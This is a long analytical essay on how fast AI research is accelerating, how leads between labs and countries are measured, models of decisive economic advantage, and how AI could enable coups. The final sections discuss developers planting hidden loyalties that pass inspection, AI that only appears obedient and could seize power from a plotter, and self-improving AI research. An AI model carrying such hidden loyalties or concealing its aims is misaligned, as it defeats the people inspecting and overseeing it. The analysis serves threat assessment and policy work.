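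*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a pseudonymous writer's thread of short posts begun that year, offers another explanation. OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Anthropic's scores showed no such change until late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic got the same boost from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 to have caused OpenAI's speed-up, so the pace can double without them.

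METR partly agrees. It thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025 and AI became the main cause later. If a new training method caused the change, Anthropic's scores should keep rising through 2027 in a roughly straight line at the new rate, but if AI is now causing the faster rise, better models should make the line steeper again.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works out what METR's estimate would mean for Anthropic's researchers. Capability depends on computing power as well as algorithms, so doubling overall progress through software alone means improving algorithms two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power for experiments stays the same, labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers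 use up the easy ones, which raises her estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about twelve times from their internal models.

That newer figure allows another rough check against the 15% threshold. Going from a fourfold to a twelvefold uplift took about six months. The forum post *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) puts the recent trend in METR's chart at 29 points a year, or about 14 points in six months. A threefold gain over 14 points is about 8% a point, still below 15%. This calculation treats points on Epoch's and Anthropic's indexes as equal and relies on staff's self-reports, so it isn't conclusive. But it suggests that even a large reported uplift does not by itself show that progress has become self-sustaining.

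Anthropic's public statements lagged behind its private estimates. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same document, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company's central estimate was just below two, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the mid-July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold, but agreed that catastrophic risk from them was low. An analyst relying on the public wording would have dated the change months too late.

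### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of its own code. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledging that publishing them gives competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands.

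*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since then, about seven times as fast. On the usual scale, this means that the probability models assigned to the correct next piece of text grew by about 2% a year before that date and about 17% a year after it.

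The forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks a backlog is the simplest explanation for a figure as high as seven times in less than a year. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. A new model ended that run of failure around March 2026, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described it as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company could then apply that research and its unused computing power together. If gw is right, OpenAI compressed two years of ordinary human progress into a few months, and the steep rate will end once the backlog is used up.

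Loss also doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) highlights that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. At the rate dprkay reads off METR's chart, the 22-point difference is about nine months of progress, none of which would have shown up in loss.

The opposite happened in 2026, when OpenAI's loss departed from its trend but broad capability indexes did not. METR's researchers hypothesized in December that this gap may arise because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

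Anthropic responded to OpenAI by publishing its own curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But the curves can't show which company is ahead unless both companies test their models on the same text.

### Google's steady index and the forecasters' new dates

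By contrast, Decrypt reported in October 2026, in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, that Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. The company's internal capability index had risen steadily, and people still steered or contributed to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment.

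A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, seemed to say something different. In an interview that The News International covered in November, he called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains. Both statements could be true. AI may have become more useful in the weeks between them, or its work may have kept progress from slowing down. He was also explaining why new Gemini models were coming out faster, and more frequent releases can make the same rate of progress look faster. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fills in scores between release dates to avoid this problem, and it still found that progress had sped up on three of the four capability measures it examined.

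The AI Futures Project's forecasts rest partly on this evidence. In April, Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028 (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). He defines this as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. He cited faster growth in the length of coding tasks that models complete on METR's tests, and how impressive he found a new Claude model.

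In the group's November update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all the authors expected that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed progress. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Their main reason was an estimate that AI was already speeding up one company's research, so their forecast is not independent confirmation of the Anthropic finding.

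Most of these results are compatible. Anthropic's figure covers scores on well-specified tasks, OpenAI's covers one stage of training, and Google's covers a different company's overall progress. Together they make it likely that at least one leading company has sped up considerably at tasks with checkable answers. The case that AI is the main cause is weaker, because the best evidence for it is secret. None of the public figures shows that the acceleration already sustains itself, although the 2026 trend is moving in that direction. If it did, a company would probably know before the public.

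### The distance between actors

We can measure the gap between a leader and a follower as the number of months since the leader had the follower's current score, or as the difference between their scores today. Dividing that difference by the leader's recent pace in points per month gives the gap in months, as long as the pace has been steady.

Among the leading American companies, the gaps between released models are small and the lead changes hands often. On October 28, 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on its overall index, though only selected users had access to it. By November 18, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra held the top two places, and Google's newly released Gemini 4 Neon ranked third. No company in this group had a public lead that would have taken a rival years to close.

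Revenue is a second measure, and companies can't raise it by training models for tests. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. At those rates, the faster-growing company would catch up in about a year if it started with a third of its rival's revenue. This measure is flawed too, because competition from free models can push prices far below what the technology is worth to users.

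Training methods seem to spread more slowly than rankings change. If nostalgebraist is right that Anthropic sped up because of the same method that had sped up OpenAI, a well-funded rival needed about a year to get the method's full benefit. OpenAI dominated the frontier for part of that time.

Chinese models trail the best American ones by some months, and so do downloadable models, whose developers publish the trained weights so that anyone with enough computing power can run them. These are separate gaps, though people often treat them as one because the best downloadable models are Chinese. A country can be close behind while keeping its best models closed. For example, Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in November 2026 without releasing its weights, claiming that it performs about as well as OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

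Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, led the downloadable models on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index on December 3. Moonshot published the model's weights only twelve days after releasing it, and from then on could no longer stop anyone from running it.

A single figure for the lag can also hide large differences between skills. Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from Kimi's training. According to The Next Web, this lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still far above its predecessor's 33%. Someone worried about attackers should therefore measure the lag in hacking rather than in general ability.

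Unreleased models are the hardest to place. METR's chart of Anthropic's progress includes some, and dprkay notes that two of them have the same dates as public models and differ from them by 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the recent rate. The full gap between internal and public models is probably larger, since dprkay takes each pair to be versions of the same underlying model, and a company may also have a newer model with no public relative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that including recent internal models raised the estimate of Anthropic's speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. With public models alone, one could still argue that Anthropic made a single jump and then continued at its old pace.

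### Falling cost

A capability can spread because it becomes cheap, even if nobody copies or steals it. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that takes $10,000 of AI use when a system first manages it would cost about $770 a year later and $59 a year after that. Within two years, a small criminal gang could afford an ability that only a government or large company could afford at first.

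Some costs have fallen much faster than the average. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold drop. The average rate would have produced a drop of about 47-fold, so it is a poor guide to when a particular dangerous ability becomes affordable.

Lower costs help outsiders only if they can get a system with the capability. If a company keeps a model to itself, the model's cost can fall 13-fold without benefiting anyone else. Lower costs also let the company run many more copies on the same chips. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, guesses that AI companies run their own models with roughly 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users do. So two actors with identical models can still have very unequal power, and falling prices may not change the ratio of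 their computing power.

### Checking a claim about a lead

Suppose an adviser tells a minister: "Company B's newest model has the same score as company A's newest model did six months ago. That score corresponds to software tasks that take a person 27 hours. So both companies can already hand three-day projects to AI, and B is only six months behind."

The 27 hours are Naam's extrapolation from benchmark scores. He estimates that the best model could complete 26.7-hour tasks with 80% reliability on September 1, 2026. His central estimate for real work inside OpenAI is about twelve minutes, and his estimate for Google is about nine, so the benchmark figure is 133 and 177 times as long, respectively. Reaching 80% is hard on real work because requests are vaguer than test questions and some may be impossible as written. Anthropic might do better than either company, but it has not published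 comparable data. Even so, the minister should not assume that either company can leave a three-day project to AI and rely on the result.

The adviser has also treated the gap between released models as the gap between the companies, but both companies probably have better models in-house. If A's best unreleased model is four months ahead of its public one and B's is one month ahead, B is actually nine months behind. If those figures are reversed, B is three months behind. The minister therefore needs to know about both companies' unreleased models, because just adding a few weeks to A's lead could make the estimate worse.

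The remaining mistake is to treat a six-month lead as a fixed amount of capability, when its size depends on the pace of progress. At Anthropic's recent pace of about 29 points a year, a six-month lead is about 14 points. At the company's pace before October 2025, the same lead would have been seven or eight points.

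## Judging whether a lead turns into lasting dominance

How much a six-month lead matters depends on whether the leader can use it to stay ahead for good before rivals catch up. Bostrom's term for that outcome is a decisive strategic advantage, which a project can have even if it never uses it to dominate anyone. RAND's term, decisive economic advantage, describes a lead that economic feedback widens until the follower can no longer restore the balance. A country could have only the economic kind if, for example, it produced ten times as much as its rivals but couldn't give them orders because they had nuclear weapons.

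### Whether one project can win a gradual race

Bostrom compares the time AI takes to go from human level to superintelligence with the leading project's head start. If the transition takes three weeks and the second project is four months behind, the first project finishes before the second has begun. *Superintelligence* (2020), a reader's summary of his chapter, gives his conclusion that a lead of months could be enough to stop every competitor and create a singleton, a single authority that nobody can challenge. *The polarity problem*, a draft on how likely such an outcome is, starts from the same comparison. According to *Superintelligence 6*, Bostrom expected a quick takeoff because, past a certain point, the AI would do most of the work of improving itself.

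If the takeoff lasts years, several projects will be going through it at once. Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that one of them could still win. His argument assumes Christiano's forecast that the future would resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times faster.

1. At several points in the past 300 years, a country 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered them all. Kokotajlo thinks the Germany of 1939 would have beaten the entire world of 1910.
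2. If progress is 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between three years and about four months does the work that 30 years did before.
3. An AI company can build such a lead by using everyone else's published discoveries and hiding its own. It doesn't have to invent more than the rest of the world combined.
4. Leaks and spying depend on people, so they won't speed up nearly as much. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb.

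He put the chance that a single project could gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30% or more. But his illustration overstates the leader's advantage. He equates a lead that has shrunk to six months with 15 to 150 years of industrial-era progress, when at the speeds he assumes it equals 5 to 50 years. Six months reaches the 30-year mark only if progress is at least 60 times faster than in the industrial era.

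By early 2021 Kokotajlo had withdrawn a more important part of the argument. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explained that he had confused a lead in secret ideas with a lead in time. Suppose the leader has 300 ideas that nobody else has and its rivals discover 100 a year, so the leader is three years ahead. If everyone then works ten times faster, the rivals discover 1,000 a year, and the leader's 300 ideas put it less than four months ahead. To be three years ahead again, it would need 3,000 secret ideas. According to the second step of his argument, the lead needed for conquest also shrinks tenfold, so the two effects cancel and faster progress alone brings the leader no closer to dominance.

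He compares projects that rely entirely on their own discoveries to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, where the distance between them grows but the time delay stays fixed. If 90% of the leader's progress comes from public research, the effect is like a strong wind pushing both cars, and the delay becomes much shorter.

The leader's own share of research therefore matters more than the pace. Kokotajlo guessed that 30% of the strategically relevant research would probably still be enough for one company at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. He also still believed that leads of four months to three years are common, and that a lead of that size would be decisive if it lasted. Christiano had agreed that a major power could pull ahead and win a war "handily", but he doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo answered that a company might take over a government instead of fighting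 it.

### Winning by growth alone

A country might also become dominant without attacking anyone. Tom Davidson describes how in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Normally, if two countries grow at the same steady rate, one that is eight times as large stays eight times as large. But if AI and robots can do all the work, a country can use its output to build more of them, which increases output further. The growth rate then rises with the size of the economy, so the larger country grows faster and becomes more than eight times as large.

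Davidson illustrates this with the equation Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is starting output, t is time in years and k is a constant. If k is 0.01 and one economy starts at 2 and another at 1, then after 40 years the first has reached 10 and the second about 1.7. The leader has gone from twice the follower's size to six times.

Trade complicates this, because countries that trade freely grow as one economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and the other countries could form a bloc and outgrow it. A leader therefore needs more than half of world output, which the United States and its allies together already produce. Davidson notes that Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and calculates that a similar rise would take the United States alone to about 70%. Eight times a quarter is 200%, so he presumably means that the ratio of American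 output to everyone else's would rise eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3.

The objection that worries Davidson most is that the leader's technology would spread. Followers can copy the leader's discoveries, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did when it used American companies' training methods to build its R1 model. The leader's own companies would also spread the technology, because AI is most valuable when combined with factories, workers and raw materials, most of which are abroad. An American AI might teach German workers to build advanced robots in an existing German plant. Those robots, and the next generation they build, would then be in Germany.

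Davidson concludes that the leading AI country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a determined and well-coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. Its government would have to block sales that would make its own companies richer. He thinks the most likely version is a group of allies that extends today's export controls on AI chips in order to outgrow authoritarian countries.

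In the comments under Davidson's post *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, Kokotajlo argued that the leader would hardly need to try to stay ahead, because copying happens at human speed. If the leader's technology advances at 100 times the normal pace and German engineers still need months to take apart and reproduce a product, their copy will be obsolete before it is ready. Davidson replied that the engineers would have AI as well, either Chinese systems a few months behind or American ones that competing companies rent out.

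By the end of the exchange, they agreed that a leader could outgrow everyone if it owned more than half of the world's useful physical capital within about six months of the end of the software boom. They still disagreed about whether factories and robots can multiply that fast. Davidson showed how much this matters with an example in which a company owns $1 trillion of machinery and has nine months before a rival catches up, while the rest of the world owns about $400 trillion. The company ends with $512 trillion if its machinery doubles every month, but only about $1.7 trillion if it doubles once a year, which was Davidson's estimate for the period just after AGI. He later raised his estimate of the company's chances, since its AI would by then be well beyond AGI.

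Suppliers could slow the leader too. ASML, a Dutch company, has a near-monopoly on the most advanced chipmaking machines. Davidson suggested that ASML could refuse a poor offer from the leader, wait six months and sell to the runner-up. Kokotajlo thought the leader could buy ASML, steal its data or outbid it for its own suppliers.

Even a 90% share of world output might not last. Once the leader reaches the limits of technology, its growth stops and others catch up. To prevent that, it would have to use its temporary lead to take something that nobody can copy. Forethought's example is energy in space, because less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth. Davidson leaves open whether a country with 60% of world output could take much more than 60% of that energy.

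### Adopting faster than the inventor

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks that power has historically shifted when one economy adopted a general-purpose technology, one with uses almost everywhere, faster than the others did. The arguments above all treat the country that invents first as the likely winner. In his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Ding criticises scholars for concentrating on which country led in textiles and steam engines, and later in electricity and chemicals. Germany had the world's leading chemical industry around 1900, but the United States gained more by spreading machine tools through ordinary manufacturing.

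If Ding is right, one country could pull ahead even if every country had the same AI models, because its hospitals, factories and ministries used them better. He told The Wire China that political leaders focus on the wrong things in the AI race and that America is better than China at spreading key technologies. Poorer countries have also shown that they can catch up by adopting technology. The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the past 25 years as a "great convergence", in which many developing nations grew faster than the richest ones. It predicts that generative AI will start a new economic wave.

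### Three gaps and the links between them

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) combines invention, adoption and reinvestment in one model. The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and three gaps between them: x in the quality of AI technology, z in how widely each bloc deploys AI, and h in hardware such as chips and data centres. Gaps are measured in logarithms, so zero means the blocs are equal, 0.7 means the leader has about twice as much, and 4.6 means it has a hundred times as much. A dot marks a gap's rate of change per year.

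ẋ = φ + λ₁x + β × min(z, h)

ż = ξ + ρx + λ₂z − τ × max(z − h, 0)

ḣ = ψ + μy + λ₃h

The first term in each equation is the leader's head start, which lasts for 3 to 24 months and then fades. The λ terms describe how each gap changes on its own. A negative λ₁ means the follower closes the technology gap by copying. At −0.14, the gap halves in about five years. A positive λ₁ means the leader's better AI helps it improve its AI faster than the follower can copy it.

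The other terms link the gaps. β measures how much a bloc's AI improves through use, and ρ measures how much improvements in AI widen its use. If the leader tries to deploy more AI than its hardware can run, τ reduces deployment, and only the AI that runs produces learning. μ measures how strongly the leader's extra income turns into extra hardware.

The income gap, y, depends on technology, deployment and ordinary capital such as buildings and machines:

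y = 0.3k + 0.7(x + z)

Here k is the capital gap. With "fast capital", investment follows productivity immediately and the income gap is x + z. With "slow capital", the leader has to save and build for years, so its income advantage arrives later.

### When the gaps close by themselves

Once the head start has faded, it is possible to work out from the remaining terms whether the gaps shrink or grow. If hardware is plentiful, they close only when both of these conditions hold:

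λ₁ + λ₂ < 0

λ₁ × λ₂ > β × ρ

In the second condition, the product on the left represents the forces that close the gaps, and the product on the right represents a loop in which better AI leads to wider use, which makes the AI better.

Scarce hardware changes the loop. Deployment can no longer grow freely, so the leader's income has to buy hardware before it can use more AI and learn from it. With fast capital, the gaps then close if λ₁ + λ₃ + μ < 0 and

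λ₁ × (λ₃ + μ) > β × μ

(The pull of τ must also exceed λ₂, which it always does when λ₂ is negative.) Sytsma describes four imaginary worlds, and the two tests give these results:

| World | Plentiful hardware | Scarce hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall: AI progress stalls and followers catch up | 0.0625 against 0.005: gaps close | 0.06 against 0.0005: gaps close |
| Stable gap: moderate catch-up and moderate feedback | 0.0225 against 0.08: gaps widen | 0.015 against 0.010: gaps close |
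| Development flywheel: fast catch-up, very strong feedback | 0.04 against 0.81: gaps widen | 0.02 against 0.09: gaps widen |
| Intelligence explosion: the technology gap feeds itself | −0.01 against 0.01: gaps widen | 0.005 against 0.015: gaps widen |

In the scaling wall, λ₁ and λ₂ are both −0.25, so their product is 0.0625, while β is 0.05 and ρ is 0.1, so their product is 0.005. The development flywheel is more surprising because the gaps grow even though each would shrink at a rate of 0.2 a year if nothing linked them. There, β and ρ are both 0.9, so with plentiful hardware the sum of the two gaps grows at a continuous rate of 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 a year and doubles about every twelve months. This scenario does not require AI that improves itself.

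The stable gap shows that scarcity can help the follower, because the leader has better AI but can't run enough of it to learn much from its use. This protection depends on how much the leader reinvests (μ), since a higher μ weakens the left side of the scarce-hardware test and strengthens the right. In this world the gaps stop closing when μ passes about 0.064. On Sytsma's scale, that is roughly 6.4% of GDP a year in extra spending on AI infrastructure, not far above the 5% he assumes. Beyond that point, scarce hardware protects the leader, because the follower can't afford to match the leader's spending.

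When hardware is plentiful, slow capital delays the growth of the income gap but never determines whether the gap grows.

### Twenty years, 4,000 times

Nobody knows the true values of these terms, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years of competition, drawing the values at random from wide ranges. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the gaps tended to close and the percentage in which the leader became at least 100 times as rich as the follower.

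| Head start | Gaps close, fast capital | Hundredfold, fast capital | Hundredfold, slow capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4 | 45.8 | 38.8 |
| 6 months | 20.2 | 52.8 | 44.8 |
| 12 months | 20.6 | 56.6 | 45.6 |
| 24 months | 21.6 | 62.0 | 58.4 |

A longer head start makes the eventual gap larger where the gaps widen, but it doesn't change how often they close, because neither test includes the head start.

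Hundredfold dominance requires the leader to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than a stagnant follower for two decades. At the highest reinvestment rate in the simulations, a leader that far ahead would spend as much on hardware each year as the follower produces in ten years. In the remaining divergent runs, the leader is only about 30% richer on average after 20 years. Sytsma counts these runs as decisive economic advantages because the gaps would keep growing, but few governments would regard a 30% lead as domination.

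In 96% of the hundredfold cases, λ₁ was positive. These leaders took about ten years on average to reach the threshold. In most of the other 82 cases, the leader won more slowly by reinvesting in scarce hardware, and the development flywheel alone accounted for only two. Sytsma calls every run with a positive λ₁ an "intelligence explosion", which is a far looser definition than Cunningham and colleagues use. A run with a λ₁ of 0.01 would count, even though the technology gap would take about 70 years to double by itself.

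### What the percentages depend on

Most of the divergence in these results follows from the range Sytsma chose for λ₁. Sytsma drew λ₁ evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so 62.5% of the range is above zero, and every positive value fails both tests. It would therefore be a mistake to read the results as an 80% chance that AI leads to divergence.

The lower end of that range comes from evidence on how quickly research loses its value. The upper end has no historical precedent, and Sytsma builds it up from four numbers. AI software currently improves at a logarithmic rate of about 1.4 a year, equivalent to doubling every six months. Automating AI research makes this four times as fast, so the extra progress is three times 1.4. He then assumes that half of software progress matters for the quality of the technology, and that a quarter of the speed-up survives copying by the follower:

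0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4 ≈ 0.53

He rounds this down to 0.5. If only a tenth of the speed-up survived copying, the upper end would be 0.21 and about 41% of the range would be positive. Davidson and Kokotajlo disagree about how much of a lead survives diffusion, and in this model it is an assumption.

An analyst can mostly predict extreme dominance in the simulations from the sign of λ₁, which is positive when the technology gap feeds itself. Of roughly 2,500 runs with a positive value, about 78% reached the hundredfold gap, compared with only about 5% of roughly 1,500 runs with a negative value. Around half of the negative runs converged.

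The ranges also explain why about a fifth of runs converge. With fast capital, random values from the same ranges pass the scarce-hardware test about 20% of the time and the plentiful-hardware test about 5%. The reported result therefore depends heavily on scarce hardware. If chips and electricity became abundant, convergence would be much rarer in this model, unless copying also became easier.

Sytsma drew each term independently and kept it constant for 20 years, but in reality the terms would probably move together. AI good enough to speed up the leader's research might also be good at copying the leader's products, as Davidson suggested. Catching up might also get easier as a follower falls further behind and has more to copy. In that case, Sytsma notes, the gap would level off at a very large size.

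A more basic assumption is that AI can replace human workers completely. While people still do much of the work, extra AI adds less to output, so a lead in AI takes longer to become a lead in income. Sytsma shows that incomplete replacement weakens the feedback from deployment but doesn't rule out a decisive economic advantage. The assumption still limits how well the model applies to the next few years, when companies will have AI that does some jobs well and others badly.

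The simulations also leave out the case that interests Ding, in which one bloc leads in invention and the other in adoption, because the leader always starts level or ahead in technology, deployment and hardware. The equations can handle that case, though. In the development flywheel with plentiful hardware, the bloc with the combined lead in technology and deployment wins. If the inventor leads by 0.2 in technology but trails by 0.3 in deployment, the adopter has a combined lead of 0.1, and within a few years it leads in both.

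Sytsma's model also leaves out alliances. They matter because, by Davidson's calculation, three-quarters of the world economy could outgrow the other quarter by trading within one bloc. A follower in the model can't find partners or use force, but a government that expects to stay behind permanently may consider both.

Finally, a hundredfold gap in output can reflect a short delay. If both economies followed the same path and doubled every month, a follower with a hundredth of the leader's output would be less than seven months behind. What happens to the follower then depends on what the leader can do to it during those months.

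### Stopping a leader that is already ahead

Sytsma also tested two strategies a follower could use after the leader had become five times as rich. In the stronger one, "full-stack denial", the follower restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and slows its construction of new hardware. The other, "ecosystem containment", limits where the leader's AI can spread, for example through technical standards and rules on what allied governments may buy.

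Strong denial prevented a hundredfold gap in 92.8% of the cases without an intelligence explosion and in 11.5% of the cases with one. In the explosion cases where it failed, it delayed the gap by about 1.3 years on average. Strong containment prevented the gap in 19.3% of the cases without an explosion and in 0.8% of the cases with one.

The 92.8% comes from only about 80 runs. The 11.5% comes from far more, but it depends a good deal on how much denial Sytsma counted as "strong". His strongest denial lowers λ₁ by 0.06. A run that starts with a λ₁ of 0.3 still has 0.24 afterwards, so the technology gap continues to reinforce itself. A policy that lowered λ₁ by 0.3 would presumably do much better, but it isn't clear what such a policy would be.

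Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. That fits the explosion cases, where strong denial worked about a quarter of the time if it began early and much less often if it began later. It fits the other cases less well, because strong denial lost little of its effect from one early starting point to the next, while weak denial at the fivefold gap prevented only 30.1% of hundredfold outcomes. A follower facing a slower, hardware-driven leader may therefore have time to prepare a forceful response.

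To use denial, the follower would also need to control something the leader needs. By the time the policy starts, the follower has a fifth of the leader's income, and the leader probably has more chips. Denial could work if the follower's bloc included a supplier that the leader couldn't replace, such as ASML, and if that supplier cooperated. In most export controls today, however, the stronger side restricts the weaker. A follower without such a supplier would have to rely on containment, which rarely worked in the simulations, or find another way to slow the leader.

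## Judging whether a few people in the leading country or company can take control

A country can outgrow all its rivals while most of its citizens lose power. Sytsma's model treats each bloc as a single actor, but inside a bloc the gains go to whoever can give orders to its AI systems. That could be an elected government that answers to courts and voters, or a few people in one company's head office.

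How power is divided within the leading country also affects how long its lead lasts. Davidson's argument about outgrowing the world requires a government that blocks sales its own companies would profit from. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), a podcast interview, he says he thinks the United States is unlikely to put that much economic pressure on other countries while power within it is spread out. Competing American companies would sell AI abroad and push the price down, whereas a dictator could order all of them to charge foreigners as much as possible.

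### Why rulers have needed other people

A ruler who wants to break the law needs soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out the policy and citizens to comply. If enough of them refuse, the plan fails. Anthropic calls this a "natural check" in its constitution for Claude, which describes how its AI model should behave. Leaders of large organisations face a similar check, because they have to convince their staff that the organisation's aims are at least acceptable. 80,000 Hours points out that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon employs 1.5 million.

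The check is less reliable than it sounds, because people tend to refuse only when they expect others to refuse too. Davidson draws on *Seizing Power*, in which the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that a military coup is mainly a contest over expectations. Soldiers don't want to fight their own colleagues, so each tries to join the winning side. The plotters capture a radio station and announce that the army supports them, and if nobody contradicts them, the rest of the army soon will. A tenth of the army can win this way even if most of the rest preferred the old government.

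Rulers also need cooperation after they seize power. In Ghana, widespread discontent led one military government to give way to a more democratic one. An executive coup, in which a head of state gradually removes the limits on the office, needs helpers for years. Venezuela, a healthy democracy for decades, had become authoritarian by 2020. Davidson thinks mature democracies are well protected against military coups but much less protected against executive coups, and cites Hungary as a recent example of backsliding.

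AI could reduce a leader's dependence on other people's cooperation, both in seizing power and in keeping it. If machines can fight, police and administer, a leader needs fewer accomplices and can replace people who stop working in protest. If laws and technical safeguards bind military AI before it can replace soldiers, an unlawful order may still be refused. If AI replaces soldiers first, the person who commands it can stop anyone from adding those limits later.

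### Open loyalty, hidden loyalty and exclusive access

*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report for Forethought by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, identifies three ways AI could let a small group seize power.

A head of state could openly demand AI that obeys one person. American soldiers are loyal to the Constitution and expect their colleagues to be too, but a robot army would be loyal to whomever or whatever its buyers specified. Davidson thinks the Constitution clearly aims to limit a president's control over the military, but he is not confident that its text would forbid a robot army that obeys the president, since its framers never considered one. Designing military AI to stay out of politics is not a safe default, because if 90% of the machines did nothing during a constitutional crisis and the other 10% were loyal to the plotter, the 10% could win.

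A developer could give an AI system a hidden loyalty, so that it appeared to follow its published rules while serving one person or a small group. The system could then pass that loyalty on to other systems it helped build. Davidson expects hidden loyalties to become possible before AI systems can conceal aims of their own, because a company could put enormous research effort into hiding a loyalty, while an AI that acquired its own aims by accident would have to work out for itself how to pass every test. In August 2025, he thought models were still too erratic for anyone to do this without being caught.

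A group with exclusive access has much better AI than its opponents, so it gets better advice on strategy, law and persuasion. Davidson doubts that this advantage would be enough by itself and thinks the group would mainly use it to get loyal AI into the armed forces and ministries. The group could skip that step only if superintelligent AI could design new weapons and build them quickly in a few factories, which he describes as one of the more "sci-fi-esque" claims about such systems.

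Fast progress widens a lead, which makes exclusive access to the leading AI systems more valuable. It also makes hidden loyalties in AI systems harder to detect, because inspectors' tools fall behind the systems they inspect. Elections become a weaker check because more changes between them. If progress ran ten times faster than it does today, a four-year term would contain 40 years of change at the present pace. Slow progress gives legislators and inspectors time to respond, but it offers less protection against a head of state who takes power openly, because executive coups have always taken years. Slow progress in robotics delays such a leader most.

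It also matters whether developers learn to make AI obedient before outsiders learn to check whom it obeys. Podcast host Daniel Filan pointed out that a president with a loyal robot army would be relying on successful alignment research. Hidden loyalties are easiest to get away with if developers can make AI obedient long before outsiders can inspect it. If inspection comes first, hidden loyalties become a bad gamble, because someone could test a stored copy of the model years later and expose the plot.

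If AI only seems obedient, a plotter might seize power and then lose it to the AI. Filan hoped this danger would deter company leaders. Davidson replied that a company confident enough to sell a model widely would probably also trust it in a coup, but he agreed that real worry about misalignment would make a company hesitate.

### Four possible winners

The lengths in the table are rough, and they follow from how each group would have to gain power.

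| Possible winner | What must come early | Exclusive window needed |
|---|---|---|
| Company leadership | Automated AI research, and AI that can hide whom it serves | Probably more than a year, until the state depends on the company's AI |
| Head of government | AI and robots that can replace soldiers and officials | None over rivals, but the machines must be in service before the law limits their use |
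| Security services | AI for hacking and surveillance | Perhaps weeks or months, until others repair the flaws or get the same tools |
| Broad public | Cheap tools for inspecting AI, understanding events and coordinating | None, but everyone else's windows must be short |

Company leaders have exclusive access to their AI by default, but they have no army, and no company today earns even 1% of world output. To take power, they would have to get their AI into institutions that other people control and keep its loyalty to them secret throughout. Davidson doubts that one general model will ever control an army's weapons directly. He expects armies to use hundreds of specialised systems, with contractors checking the designs and officers already worried about foreign spies.

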